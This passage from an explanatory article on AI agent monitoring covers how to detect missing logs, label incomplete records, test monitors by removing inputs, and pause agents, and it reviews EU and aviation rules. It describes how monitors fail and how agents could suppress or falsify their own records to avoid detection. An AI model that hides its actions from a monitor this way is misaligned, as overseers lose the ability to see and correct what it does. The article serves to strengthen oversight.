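**Heartbeats.** A heartbeat is a signal sent at regular intervals to show that a connection works. The software that runs an agent could send one to the monitor every few seconds and number each record. If records 41, 42 and 45 arrive, 43 and 44 are missing. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may also be necessary. Without them, an auditor may be unable to tell whether an approval step never happened or was just not recorded. The paper considers this an open measurement problem.

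Finding a workload that nobody connected to the monitor requires an independent count, because numbering cannot reveal it. If the servers that run the agents' tools count 10,000 calls and the monitor has received 8,500, the difference of 1,500 indicates missing input, much as a residual between two instruments indicates a fault. OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, which could expose a monitor running without useful inputs.

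**Validity status.** Each record could carry a label such as "complete", "truncated" or "no reasoning". The monitor's verdict would carry the same label if the missing part could change the verdict. Nian and colleagues use three possible outcomes when checking an agent against a rule: complied, violated or undecidable from the record. For example, if a rule requires human approval before an agent uses a certain tool, but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains.

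*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) presents a program that checks whether an AI system harms particular groups and has two results for when it is unable to tell. It returns "cannot_determine" if it has no observations of a required group, and "unsupported" if the data collection method is known to be biased.

**Input-removal tests.** OpenAI and Anthropic already test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff constructed to contain harmful actions. Testers could remove the tool results, the reasoning or every tenth record from these transcripts and count how many attacks the monitor still catches. The studies above removed whole kinds of input. Scattered losses, like those from an unreliable data link, need separate tests because losing one more record might hide an attack that was still obvious with nine missing.

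**Coverage reports.** GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends publishing figures for the later stages, because a filter or a reviewer can dismiss a transcript that the monitor flagged. If the filters in the running example keep 80% of correct flags and reviewers escalate 90% of those, overall detection falls from 76.5% to 55%.

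A report should also account for the cases that nobody could judge. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a study of automatic auditing for agents, excluded 17 of 1,809 actions because the records did not contain enough evidence to verify what had happened to a file. It set the exclusion rule before scoring the auditors, and it reports that an auditor should have blocked 14 of the 17. Without that breakdown, a reader could easily assume that the excluded cases resembled the rest.

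*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes withholding a safety result when the records do not show what the monitor observed. In a constructed example, the check blocked a run with an evidence score of 0.542 and passed a better-documented version that scored 0.667. The example shows how such a check would work, but not whether it prevents harm.

Under its new procedure for alerts, OpenAI expects teams that receive a page to pause the flagged activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. A company could apply the same default when a monitor stops receiving records.

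Pausing is easier for most agents than for an airliner, because a coding task can usually wait. But if 1,000 agents share a data link, a brief interruption would stop them all. A graded response would disrupt less work. As soon as records stop, the system could block actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending money, and let other work continue for a few minutes before pausing it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that once the conditions for stopping are met, the controls must act without waiting for the agent to respond.

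The strictest option is to record and check each action before it runs, so that an agent cannot act through that route without leaving a record. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that does this and makes later changes to the record detectable, so speed is a weak objection for most tasks. Making sure that agents have no other route is harder, and this is what failed in the Hugging Face incident.

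### Where the comparison with sensors weakens

An AI agent can cause the loss of its own records, whereas rising petrol does not disconnect a tank's gauge. The agent might cause the loss deliberately, or by crashing the computer that keeps the log while attempting something it should not. Similarly, the stall on Air France Flight 447 silenced the stall warning. With agents, the connection between the hazard and the missing data can be much closer, because agents can learn which behaviour avoids detection.

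Harm may not be spread evenly across logged and unlogged actions. If an agent's harmful actions are five times as likely as its harmless ones to lose their logs, a 15% gap in the logs could contain most of the harm. The program in *Post-Audit Mirage* assumes that missing outcomes are unrelated to whether harm occurred, and it cannot detect when that assumption is false unless someone declares it. Collecting more records with the same gaps would not help.

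Independent records are a better defence. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) takes its evidence from logs that the agents cannot manipulate, covering tool calls, resource access and messages. It also compares the environment before and after each run. *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes sending records to the monitor through a one-way channel, so that the agent can neither alter them nor learn what the monitor found. If an agent falsifies the command before its record enters the channel, however, the monitor still receives a false record.

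Failure rates are also harder to estimate for AI monitors. Boeing could count sensor failures over many years of 737 flights, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and each replacement can change both how agents misbehave and how well monitors detect it. Catch rates from synthetic attacks fill part of the gap. Anthropic has reported rates above 80%, according to Charnock and colleagues, but GovAI points out that such figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. AI companies therefore have no dependable equivalent of the table of tested error rates that a tank operator could consult after losing a sensor.

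A monitor's stated confidence cannot replace such a table. A language model asked how sure it is that a transcript is harmless bases its answer on the part it received. Even if its confidence was well calibrated on complete transcripts, its answer could stay at "95%" with the decisive tool result missing, like the petrol tank's score when the sensors stuck.

Ordinary software can calculate coverage without relying on the model's judgement. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, models identify suspicious actions and cite evidence, then ordinary software checks the citations against the record and applies a fixed rule. An unsupported claim by a model cannot block an action by itself. The same software could count the missing records and prevent a verdict of "harmless" when there are too many.

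### European rules on logs and AI inputs

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to record events automatically. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for checking compliance, cites Articles 12 and 19 for the logging duties, including the requirement to keep logs for at least six months. For human oversight, the tool checks whether people can disregard, override or reverse an AI system's output in time.

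These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

It is less clear whether the Act will require logs of agents' actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that it does not. That is compatible with Article 12, which applies to high-risk systems and does not single out agents. A company whose coding agent is not classed as high-risk would have no duty under that article to log the agent's actions. The logging rules also set no minimum share of activity that a monitor must examine.

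The Act may not cover internal testing at all. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident probably escapes its reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that European rules may not apply to the internal model that did most of the work. If so, the Act would not have required a report on the workload that OpenAI's monitors failed to cover.

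Aviation guidance deals more directly with degraded inputs. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to design systems that monitor whether their inputs stay within the conditions for which their performance is assured, and that report this to users. In November 2025 it began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Under an equivalent rule, an AI monitor would have to report to reviewers when a transcript was longer or less complete than those used to test it.
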